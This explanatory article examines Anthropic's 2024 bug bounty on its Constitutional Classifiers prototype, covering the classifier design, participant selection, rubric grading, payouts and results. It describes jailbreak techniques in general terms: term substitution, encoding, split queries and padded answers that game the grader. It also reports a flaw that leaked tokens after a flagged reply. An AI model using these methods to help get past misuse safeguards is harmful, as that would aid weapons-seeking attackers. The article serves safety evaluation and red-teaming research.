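# Anthropic's 2024 HackerOne bug bounty on the Constitutional Classifiers prototype

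## What was Anthropic testing, and why did it offer a bounty?

In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, invited 405 outsiders to break a prototype safety system. It ran the test through HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security researchers. The prototype guarded one Claude model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten of the test's target queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts had produced none. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

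The participants were red-teamers: people who attack a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses.

### Jailbreaks, and why universal ones matter more

AI companies train language models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks flood the model with very long prompts, and others change the style of the text, for example with odd capitalisation. Researchers described attacks of this kind more than ten years ago, but Anthropic wrote in the post accompanying its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

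Most jailbreaks are narrow and might work on one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain, effectively removing the model's safeguards there.

Anthropic cared about universal jailbreaks because it was worried about non-experts who want to carry out a long technical process and need help at nearly every stage. Experts in a weapons field have less need of a chatbot. A jailbreak that works only once doesn't meet any of the three needs that Sharma and colleagues argue a non-expert has. The model's answers must be reliable, since a novice can't check them, and they must cover most of the distinct problems that arise. They must also be specific, because general textbook knowledge isn't enough to carry out a laboratory procedure.

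The paper includes a toy model of a process with *N* steps, all of which must succeed. With an answer as detailed as an unrestricted model would give, a novice completes each step 95% of the time. With half the detail the figure is 50%, and with less than that it is 5%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with full detail and 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, with half. Sharma and colleagues assumed these percentages rather than measuring them, and they note that real novices could recover from some mistakes by asking follow-up questions. Still, the model helps show why they considered partial answers, and answers to only a few questions, much less dangerous than full answers to everything.

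This reasoning assumes that the attacker needs a lot of help. Anthropic defended that assumption in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), saying it expected non-experts to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. It acknowledged that a novice might instead extract a good plan in one short session and then carry it out alone. Anthropic thought this less likely and left such cases out of its primary analysis, but said its protection against them was weaker. If it misjudged the likelihood, testing for universal jailbreaks addressed the wrong threat, or at best only part of the right one.

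### How the prototype worked

Anthropic built the prototype around the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had its usual training to refuse harmful requests. It added two classifiers, models that here sorted text as harmful or harmless. The input classifier checked what the user sent, and the output classifier checked the reply as Claude wrote it.

The classifiers learned what to block from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic had already used a constitution in an earlier technique, Constitutional AI, to shape Claude's behaviour, but here it only defined classes of content. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The constitution for the bounty covered CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues did not publish it, but they did publish a later one that covers only chemical weapons. It is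 also unclear how fully the prototype's constitution described permitted content, because they write in the main text that they later expanded the list of harmless topics, but in an appendix that they later added one.

A list of rules is not yet training data, so the next step was to generate some. Sharma and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. A helpful-only model, which is a model trained to help without being trained to refuse, wrote queries spanning the categories in the constitution.
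2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless replies to those queries, and another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques invented further attacks, some of them spread over many turns of conversation.

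The team also added a pool of harmless material, so that the classifiers would train on plenty of text they should allow. The method's appeal is speed, because when a new threat appears, someone can edit the constitution and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

Anthropic then made both classifiers by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which means training it further for the new task. The prototype therefore used three copies of the model, one to answer, one to check the question and one to check the answer. This was expensive to run, as Anthropic later acknowledged.

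The input classifier took in the user's entire input, along with a description of the task, and gave its verdict by predicting the next words. The team also trained it to block attempts to set up a code with Claude, or to disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. They did this because the output classifier saw only the reply, and might not recognise harmful content if a user persuaded Claude to answer in a private code.

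The output classifier had a harder task because chatbots display their replies as they write them. A filter that waited for the end would either delay the whole reply or act after the user had seen it. Anthropic's classifier therefore updated its score at every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating the probability that the complete reply would be harmful given only the part written so far. Once the score passed a set threshold, the system stopped the reply.

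Training such a classifier raises a small puzzle. Each example has one label for the whole text, but the classifier must give a score at every position. Sharma and colleagues penalised it at each position for the gap between its score and the final label, and added a term for ordinary next-word prediction to keep the training stable. They then had to decide which score to count. The obvious choice is the score at the current token. But stopping a reply is final, so in use what matters is the highest score reached so far. Training on the highest score alone gave better results in principle and could be unstable in practice, since only one position in each example then taught the classifier anything. They blended the two:

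score used in training = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω started at 0 and rose steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

When the team compared the two designs on later classifiers, the next-word method used for the input classifier performed better than token-by-token scoring at classifying both inputs and outputs. They kept token-by-token scoring for the output classifier because it made live streaming simpler.

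Anthropic used separate classifiers rather than just training Claude to refuse better, partly because of preliminary experiments with a similar approach. Sharma and colleagues found that training a model on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Separate classifiers also let the team update the filters without retraining Claude.

### Two imperfect filters

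Neither classifier had to be perfect. Sharma and colleagues cite the psychologist James Reason's "swiss-cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of defense has holes, but a stack of layers lets something through only where the holes line up. An attacker who disguises a question well enough to pass the input classifier still has to get a readable harmful answer past the output classifier. An attacker who wants the answer disguised has to ask for that, and the input classifier checks for such requests. Using both classifiers is better than using one only because they fail on different attacks.

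The bounty gave some evidence that the blind spots differed. The researchers ran a random tenth of participants' prompts against several versions of the system. They counted a prompt as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a helpful-only model.

| System | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Claude with refusal training only | about 14% |
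| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these figures, the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of what the input classifier had let through. In the top row, a model with no safeguards "failed" 84% of the time, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to participants changing the meaning of their questions to slip past the filters. Many of the prompts no longer asked for the forbidden information. Although the table is a fair guide to how much each layer added on this set of prompts, it is a poor measure of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

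### The announcement of August 2024

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in a product and report them privately. Bounties are common in computer security. They uncover faults that a company's own staff have missed, and they give finders a reason to report those faults rather than exploit them. These programmes had mostly not covered jailbreaks. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*) that many developers' bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people in the field broadly accepted that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. Paying for each new jailbreak makes little sense if everyone already knows that models can be jailbroken.

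Anthropic already had an invite-only programme with HackerOne that rewarded researchers for finding safety problems in its publicly released models. (This seems to conflict with an Axios report that no technology company had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.) On 8 August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company announced a different bounty, which would give participants early access to a safety system it had not yet deployed so that they could find flaws before the public relied on it.

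Anthropic offered up to $15,000, but only for new universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". One-off failures would not qualify. Axios gave the example of a model that revealed credit card details once, in a way nobody could repeat. Anthropic invited experienced AI security researchers and people with a record of finding jailbreaks to apply by 16 August, and said it would contact successful applicants in the autumn. It also linked the programme to its other commitments, including the voluntary AI commitments that the White House had announced in 2023.

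The announcement named two high-risk areas, CBRN and cybersecurity. In the test that Sharma and colleagues later reported, all ten target queries concerned CBRN. Neither the announcement nor the paper explains why the test left out cybersecurity.

### The policy behind the bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty mainly because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment adopted in September 2023 to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) placed its existing models at ASL-2 and promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had attacked the deployment thoroughly and failed to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. The tests had to cover at least CBRN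 and cybersecurity. That version was in force when Anthropic announced the bounty, which covered the same two areas.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It set a specific threshold for CBRN weapons, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that reached the threshold would need the ASL-3 safeguards before release. Cybersecurity no longer had such a threshold, and Anthropic moved it to a list of capabilities under continuing assessment. This may be why the bounty dropped cybersecurity, an inference consistent with the timing.

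The new version also changed the red-teaming standard by requiring Anthropic to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm. Because of the word "consistently", a safeguard could leak occasionally and still meet the standard, but it would fail if a universal jailbreak worked against it. The bounty tested almost the same thing. Anthropic says that universal jailbreaks were widely available and easy for almost anyone to use when it made the ASL-3 commitment, so it had promised to solve a problem it did not yet know how to solve.

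The classifiers were one of four layers in plans dated October 2024 on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026): controls on who gets access, real-time classifiers on prompts and replies, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. The bounty tested the classifiers. It was also meant to help the other layers, since any jailbreak a participant reported could become training data for the next set of classifiers.

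In a review of the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) credited it with pushing the company to develop input and output classifiers. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that researchers had prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He added that it was not obvious this had been the best use of their time.

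Anthropic was preparing for a successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the test, that might cross the ASL-3 threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an ASL-2 model, and Anthropic's rules allowed the company to sell it without the classifiers. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

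## How were the red-teamers chosen, judged and paid?

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Almost all of them came through the August 2024 announcement, though Sharma and colleagues note that the company recruited six in other ways. The application form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus, another of its models, grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. It also considered how much time applicants could give.

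The program accepted roughly half of the applicants. Those accepted included professors and other academic researchers, contractors who had red-teamed language models before, and newcomers. Most said they had some experience of jailbreaking, and some hunted bugs full-time.

Anthropic was about to pay strangers to extract answers about weapons, so it needed to ask applicants about ethics. But a score based on their own answers is weak evidence, since a dishonest person can write an honest-sounding reply. The screening also made the test less realistic, because it was meant to keep out the people most likely to misuse a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers represent only some of the possible attackers.

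The form tested for skill at jailbreaking rather than knowledge of chemistry or biology. One commenter on a forum post by Sharma and colleagues thought this was a gap and suggested recruiting people with undergraduate, graduate and doctoral training in chemistry, because a real attacker would be "someone who knows a decent amount of the field". The suggestion fits Anthropic's CBRN threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training. Someone with that training might ask for the same information in less suspicious words, or notice when an answer was wrong. Anthropic partly made up for missing expertise by telling participants which answers had passed, but that would not have helped them phrase the questions. Sharma and colleagues do not break down the group by scientific training.

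Many of the 405 people Anthropic invited did little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning that they sent the system at least 15 queries and that the classifiers blocked them at least three times. This is a low threshold, so 183 is a better guide than 405 to how many people really tested the prototype.

### Ten questions and one retry

Participants had about two months to work on the same ten queries and could use any technique. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, so they knew about both classifiers from the start.

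Sharma and colleagues call the ten queries "non-infohazardous", which presumably means that the answers would do little damage if they got out. That was a sensible precaution with hundreds of outsiders involved. But it is in tension with the paper's advice to test with questions that a malicious person would really need answered, because the closer a test comes to that, the more dangerous a successful answer is.

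Participants used Anthropic's API or its developer console and sent their reports to HackerOne. Each report had to include Claude's answers and the message IDs, and Anthropic asked for a decoded copy of any encoded answers. If at least two answers in a report passed, Anthropic used the IDs to retrieve the original exchange and grade it again, so nobody could earn money by inventing or editing an answer.

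HackerOne's staff ran the automated grader and told the participant which answers had passed, but not their scores. For most of the programme, the participant could then revise the report and submit it once more. Sharma and colleagues call this design conservative because it gave participants more feedback than a real attacker would get.

Participants in the 2024 bounty got only one retry, so someone who was close to a passing answer on several questions had one chance to fix them all. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demo in which anyone could attack a later version of the system, with repeated feedback from the grader. On one of the demo's questions, Anthropic found that participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to succeed. The bounty gave participants better information than a real attacker would have, but fewer chances to use it than the demo did.

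HackerOne received 113 reports. Triagers marked 17 as not applicable, and the researchers then removed nine that attacked the wrong domain and two that were later resubmitted, leaving 85 for the analysis. At least 70 of the 183 active participants never submitted a report.

### How the grading worked

Anthropic used language models to judge whether an answer was detailed enough to count, by comparing it with how a helpful-only model would have answered the same question.

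For each query, Anthropic collected five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer, grouped by topics such as the duration of a step or the equipment for it. A typical answer covered 8 to 18 topics. The language model then merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers shared and generally dropping the rest.

Each topic in the rubric is worth one point, which an answer earns by including at least one of the phrases listed under that topic. Anthropic told the model to leave words that already appeared in the question out of the rubric, so that nobody could score by repeating the question. It also told the model to avoid general knowledge, routine safety advice and words that might appear in a refusal.

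Even a helpful-only answer rarely covers the whole rubric. Most cover about two-thirds of it, and the share depends on how open-ended the question is and how confident the model is. Anthropic therefore set the pass mark relative to α, the average number of rubric topics that the helpful-only answers covered:

pass mark = α / 2, rounded up

Suppose a query has a rubric of 12 topics, and helpful-only answers cover 8 of them on average. Then α is 8 and the pass mark is 4, so an answer can pass by covering a third of the rubric. If α were 7, the pass mark would still be 4, because half of 7 is 3.5, which rounds up. Anthropic used this half-detail threshold to decide payments. In their analysis, Sharma and colleagues also applied a full-detail threshold, which required about as much detail as an average helpful-only answer, or 8 topics in this example.

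Every topic counts the same, so an answer loses one point whether it leaves out a step the whole procedure depends on or something anyone could look up. "Half the detail" therefore means half the topics, which may provide much more or much less than half the usefulness.

Some participants got Claude to disguise its replies, for example by encoding them, and the grader had to undo this before scoring. A language model first read the participant's prompt and wrote instructions for decoding any reply the prompt might produce. It then used those instructions to rewrite the actual reply in plain English. Anthropic instructed the model at both steps not to add or correct any information, because it might otherwise have filled in missing science and raised the score.

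A language model then marked each topic as present or absent, accepting synonyms. Anthropic instructed it to ignore any request for a high score in the reply, and to give credit for a key phrase even if the surrounding text was irrelevant or the answer as a whole made little sense. This meant that a real answer hidden in padding still counted, but it also rewarded padding.

For its later automated tests, Anthropic added one more check. A language model looked at the original question, the answer and the score together, and decided whether the answer really dealt with the question. Sharma and colleagues found that this separate step reduced the number of harmless answers that the grader marked as harmful. They did not use it in the bounty, where the count of topics settled the matter, and some participants learned to collect points with long or loosely related answers. (The later tests also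 had a lower pass mark, a quarter of α with a minimum of two topics, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the bounty's.)

Scores that are too high make the prototype look weaker than it was, so this flaw doesn't undermine Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Scores that are too low would undermine it, and a participant might have received one for extracting a correct answer that took a different route from the helpful-only answers and so missed many of their topics. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics could produce both kinds of error, but don't estimate how often either happened.

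The half-detail threshold also gave participants no financial reason to improve an answer once it had passed, and Sharma and colleagues concede that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. This matters because some of their most favourable results use the full-detail threshold, which Anthropic paid nobody to reach. In the February 2025 demo, where only passing counted, the average score of passing answers was less than one point above the pass mark on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic thought this was probably because people moved on to the next question as soon as they passed.

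### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic scaled the payment for each report by the number of target queries answered, up to the $15,000 maximum, although it had promised nothing for partial success in the announcement. It paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 to participants who filled in surveys about their working hours.

The exact pay scale is not public. Sharma and colleagues do not give it, and neither does Anthropic's call for applicants, in which Anthropic promised "detailed instructions and feedback" only to participants. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* reprints the call and adds no terms. There is therefore no way to know how much a report with, say, three passing answers earned, or how much the most successful participant made. If only the 85 reports in the analysis earned money, the average was about $1,100 a report. Divided among all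 the active participants, the total comes to about $500 each. These averages probably hide large differences, because many people submitted nothing.

It is also unclear whether participants could publish their findings. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for ordinary security bugs, whose public rules, as of May 2026, allowed researchers to disclose a flaw after receiving the company's written confirmation. But that programme excludes jailbreaks, so its rules are weak evidence about the terms of the 2024 bounty.

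*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the terms of such programmes in general. According to the post, Anthropic's current jailbreak bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement and accepts only people with relevant experience. The post recommends that AI companies lower their entry requirements, or at least offer a clear way in for people who could contribute but have no track record. It also recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports with the rewards, so that researchers can judge what is worth pursuing and whether the company pays fairly.

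The first complaint applies only partly to the 2024 bounty, which admitted newcomers. Anthropic said at the time that it was starting with invitations so it could refine its process and respond to reports promptly. The second complaint is stronger, because Sharma and colleagues did not say what any report earned. They did publish the distribution of success rates and parts of two high-scoring reports, which is more than is published for many bounties.

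Participants' own accounts of the 2024 round are hard to find, so nearly everything known about how it ran comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a successor that began in May 2025 with researchers from the earlier round, which is a small sign that some participants found the terms acceptable. The successor offered up to $25,000. By 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the top reward had reached $35,000.

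### How many hours did they spend?

The phrase "more than 3,000 hours" refers to the bottom of an estimated range. Sharma and colleagues put the most likely total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. (The appendix has 3,241 for the lower figure.)

They estimated working time from usage logs, which show when each person sent a query but not how long that person spent thinking between queries. They divided time into blocks of equal length and counted a person as working during any block in which he or she sent at least one query. The total working time is the number of such blocks multiplied by their length.

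The number of hours counted depends on the block length. If someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:20 and 11:45, two half-hour blocks contain a query, which counts as one hour of work. With one-hour blocks, two blocks still contain a query, but they count as two hours.

Sharma and colleagues chose the length by asking people. Partway through the programme, 69 participants reported how many hours they had worked, and the researchers picked the block length that best reproduced the total. They paid $50 for each response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the number of hours. (At that rate 69 responses would cost $3,450, a little more than the "almost $3K" in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference.)

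The interval is wide because the estimated total changes a lot depending on which respondents are included. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the 69 respondents and recalculated the total each time (a standard technique called bootstrapping). They then checked the method by fitting it to 45 respondents and predicting the hours of the other 24. The ordinary ranges were too narrow, and the researchers had to widen them to cover about 99.9% of the resampled results so that they contained the reported total 90% of the time.

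This procedure can't correct for exaggeration. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that if respondents overstated their hours, the researchers chose blocks that were too long, and all three figures are too high, including the lower bound. Scripts may also have sent some of the queries while their owners did something else. This seems to matter less, since leaving out queries that arrived too fast for a human changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

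The first row of the table below comes from Sharma and colleagues. The other two rows are divisions using the 183 active participants and the full $95,000, and do not appear in their paper.

| | Lower bound | Mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 3,242 | 4,720 | 7,417 |
| Hours per active participant | about 18 | about 26 | about 41 |
| Payment per hour | about $29 | about $20 | about $13 |

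The hours per person are slightly too high, because the total seems to include the time of people who did too little to count as active.

An average of about $20 an hour is low pay for skilled security work. For the May 2025 bounty, which listed a top reward of $26,000, Anthropic calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. That rate applies only to winners, while the $20 average includes everyone who earned nothing. A winner who spent 50 hours in 2024 would have made $300 an hour. Red-teamers would have had to weigh that prize against the chance of never winning it, and the low average return may be one reason why so many of those invited hardly took part.

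Although the total number of hours was large, participants averaged only 26 hours each over two months, or about three hours a week. Some must have done much more, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how the hours were distributed. Anthropic estimated that the four people who later answered every question in the February 2025 demo each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. They faced a different system and different questions, so the times aren't exactly comparable. Still, many participants in 2024 probably gave up sooner than a determined attacker would.

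## How close did anyone come to a universal jailbreak?

Nobody got answers to all ten queries. Of the 85 reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed, nine contained answers to more than six queries at the half-detail threshold, which Anthropic used for payment, so the best must have contained seven, eight or nine. At the full-detail threshold, no report contained more than five.

A real attacker can combine several jailbreaks, so the researchers also pooled each participant's reports. The most successful participant's pooled reports contained fully detailed answers to six queries.

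No single bug bounty report got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions in full detail. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), an article reprinted from MIT Technology Review, simplified this to a claim that nobody got more than five answers, which is not true if partial answers or multiple reports are counted.

Whether seven to nine answers is a near miss depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. The bounty required all ten, but Sharma and colleagues' general definition requires answers to only the vast majority of queries, so a method that answered nine would seem to satisfy that part. The definition also requires highly detailed answers, however, and the best reports fell furthest short on detail.

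Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the focus on a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial success and publish the results. But Willison's criticism of the headline is fair, because it matters little that nobody answered all ten questions if an attacker needs only one answer and 30 reports got it.

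### The report that looked universal

One report at first seemed to contain answers to every question, but Sharma and colleagues found a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system. The system should have cut off a reply as soon as the output classifier flagged it, but it could send up to 128 more tokens. That is roughly a hundred English words, enough to include several of the key phrases the grader checked for.

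Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because the fault was in the surrounding software rather than the classifier. That seems right if the question is whether the classifier can recognise harmful text, since it had flagged the text. The fault was also probably easier to fix than a blind spot in the classifier, which might require new training data.

But an attacker doesn't care which component failed. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets harmful answers out of a system, and this report may well have contained one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red-teamers should test the deployment software as well as the classifiers. By that standard, the bounty found a serious failure, and the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is true only of the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many queries the reported method would have gotten answered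 without the extra tokens.

When the output classifier correctly stops a reply partway through, the user may already have read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this happened in a later version of the system, using 10,000 jailbreak attempts. They cut each reply that the output classifier had blocked at the point where it was flagged, and asked a language model whether the text before that point was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of all attempts. They give no such figure for the prototype.

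### How participants beat the grader

Participants told Anthropic that they had tried many kinds of attack, including role-play, encoded text, text inside images, and conversations that gradually became more harmful. Some split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, and some used other language models to help.

The highest-scoring reports relied mainly on two simpler methods. One was to replace the dangerous terms in the question with harmless or vaguer ones. Claude then answered a related question that the classifiers were less likely to block. The other was to ask for a very long answer. The grader counted topics, and a long technical answer is likely to mention some of the right ones even if it is about something else.

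Sharma and colleagues published two examples of participants' answers, both to a query with a 12-topic rubric and a pass mark of 5. The answers scored 5 and 8, while a helpful-only (unrestricted) answer scored 10. After reading the answers, they judged both participants' answers to be less useful for causing harm than the helpful-only one. They say that many high-scoring answers lacked the context someone would need to act on them, but they don't say how many.

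Both examples concern the lower threshold. A pass mark of 5 means the average helpful-only answer covered more than 8 topics, so neither example had full detail. It is therefore unclear how many full-detail answers also scored higher than their usefulness warranted.

If most of the passing answers were like these, the counts overstate how much dangerous information got out.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest part of a system, and that in the bounty this was the grading rather than the safeguards. If so, participants spent some of the 3,000 hours beating the grader. A participant who could earn money with rewording and padding had less reason to look for a way to get straight answers to openly harmful questions, which was Anthropic's main worry. The bounty may therefore have tested the safeguards less thoroughly than the number of hours suggests.

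The bounty is better evidence about known attacks. Participants tried several familiar techniques, but none of the successful reports used an established universal jailbreak that works on unguarded models and leaves the harmful request explicit. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told MIT Technology Review that Anthropic had clearly shown robustness to attacks that defeat most other deployed models.

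A grader that can't reliably tell general knowledge from usable instructions may also miss real harm. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 responses to eight AI graders. One of them, a small Llama model, labeled none of the responses as complying with the harmful request, while another grader labeled 179 that way. The Llama model still agreed with the study's reference grader 78% of the time, because most of the responses were obvious refusals. It did especially badly on harmful answers presented as fiction or history.

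Bin Safi's weakest graders were small models choosing one of four labels. Anthropic's grader checked a list of topics, which was probably a better design. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human judgments and found that the two best prompt-based methods broke the judgment into parts instead of asking for one verdict. But Mu also found that non-refusals were harder to grade. On a set containing only non-refusals, human labelers marked as failures about a third of the "successes" reported by one widely used grader. The bounty's graders faced a similar problem, since participants had little reason to submit refusals.

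The February 2025 public demo provides some direct evidence of missed answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the demo's grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. They estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of results. This suggests that refusals to grade had little effect, but it doesn't show how often a rubric gave a low score to a correct answer.

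### Replaying the prompts

In the replay of a sample of participants' prompts, the success rate was 0.5% with both classifiers. It was only about 16% even on the helpful-only model, because participants had reworded so many of their questions. The classifiers therefore made attacks harder both by blocking some prompts and by pushing participants towards disguises that made the answers less useful. The replay measures only the blocking, because every system in it received prompts written with the classifiers in mind.

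This also helps explain why refusal training alone lowered the success rate only to 14%. A prompt carefully written to look harmless gives Claude little reason to refuse. Refusal training may do much more against blunt requests, which the replay wasn't designed to test.

The full system reduced the share of prompts that worked from 16% on the unrestricted model to 0.5%, or about one for every 32 that had worked before. Saying that it stopped 99.5% of attacks would be misleading, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway.

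The success rate is per prompt, and an attacker can send hundreds. At 0.5%, 200 prompts would produce one success on average. The sample also mixed people's first attempts with prompts they had refined for weeks, so a skilled attacker's later prompts probably did better than the average.

### From ten queries to fifty steps

Sharma and colleagues fed the performance of their best participant into their toy model of a long technical process, in which a novice's chance of completing a step is 95% with full detail and 50% with half. Without classifiers, every answer has full detail. With them, the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time, matching the best participant's six out of ten, and half detail otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

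0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The difference between a 0.95 and a 0.77 chance of success per step compounds. Over ten steps, the overall chance of success falls from 60% to 7%. Over 50 steps, it falls from 7.7% to about one in 470,000, a 36,000-fold reduction.

The paper gives a larger figure, a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, which comes from simulating many attackers. The figures probably differ because one is a mean and the other is a median. A few lucky attackers get full detail on far more than 30 of the 50 steps, which raises the average chance of success without changing the typical attacker's chance much.

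The model favors the attacker in one respect, because it assumes they always get at least half the detail. Anyone who got that much with one method on all ten target queries would have won the $15,000. The model therefore covers roughly what a bounty winner could have done, and it still predicts that the winner would almost certainly fail. That prediction depends heavily on the assumption that having only half the detail cuts the success rate to 50%.

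It depends even more on the assumptions that steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real processes don't work like this and call the model illustrative. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The first row uses both assumptions, and the other two rows, which are not in the paper, each change one.

| Assumption, for 50 steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
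|---|---|---|---|
| One try per step, all steps independent | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |
| One retry after each failed step | 88% | 6.6% | about 13-fold |
| 60% chance of full detail on every step, otherwise half detail on every step | 7.7% | 4.6% | about 1.7-fold |

The second row assumes that the novice notices each failure and that a retry has the same odds as the first attempt. Neither is guaranteed in a laboratory, where a mistake may go unnoticed until much later. Still, a single retry removes nearly all of the reduction.

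The third row describes an attacker who either has a universal jailbreak with full detail or doesn't. The bounty results don't fit that description, since even the best reports did well on some queries and badly on others. But they don't look like 50 independent outcomes either, because a good technique is likely to help with many steps and a good patch is likely to block it on many.

The model also treats every step as equally hard, but the gap between four successful reports and more than 30 shows that they aren't. On its own, this mistake makes the model overestimate the attacker's chances. Suppose that half the steps have a 95% chance of success and the other half 59%, which still averages 77%. The chance of finishing all 50 is then about four times lower than with 77% at every step. In practice, though, an attacker could look elsewhere for help with the hard steps. If a textbook or an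 accomplice can supply what Claude won't, the classifiers lose most of the value they have in the model.

The 95% figure also looks too high. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks that modelled a virology workflow. About half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

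Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, so three tasks would have taken roughly 16. If participants had a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, more than 40% of the AI group should have finished all three. Success also varied a lot between tasks. On the core task with the highest success rate, 69% of the AI group succeeded, even though participants could try as often as they liked.

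Other evidence is less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a large improvement but still far below 95%. Newer models may well help more in the laboratory than the mid-2025 ones did. But if unrestricted answers are much less useful than Sharma and colleagues assumed, the classifiers have less harm to prevent, however large the percentage reduction.

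### What the results leave out

Anthropic required only half the detail for payment, so participants were aiming below full detail. The five full-detail answers in one report are therefore a minimum for what a determined attacker could have extracted.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that new techniques will appear, and that the bounty tested only a chatbot answering preset questions. Its results may not carry over to other uses, such as an AI agent using software tools on a long task. Part of the prototype's strength also came from refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, and even a useless system could survive the bounty by refusing everything.

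*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites the bounty as one of the large red-teaming exercises whose results are hard to connect to a decision about whether a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

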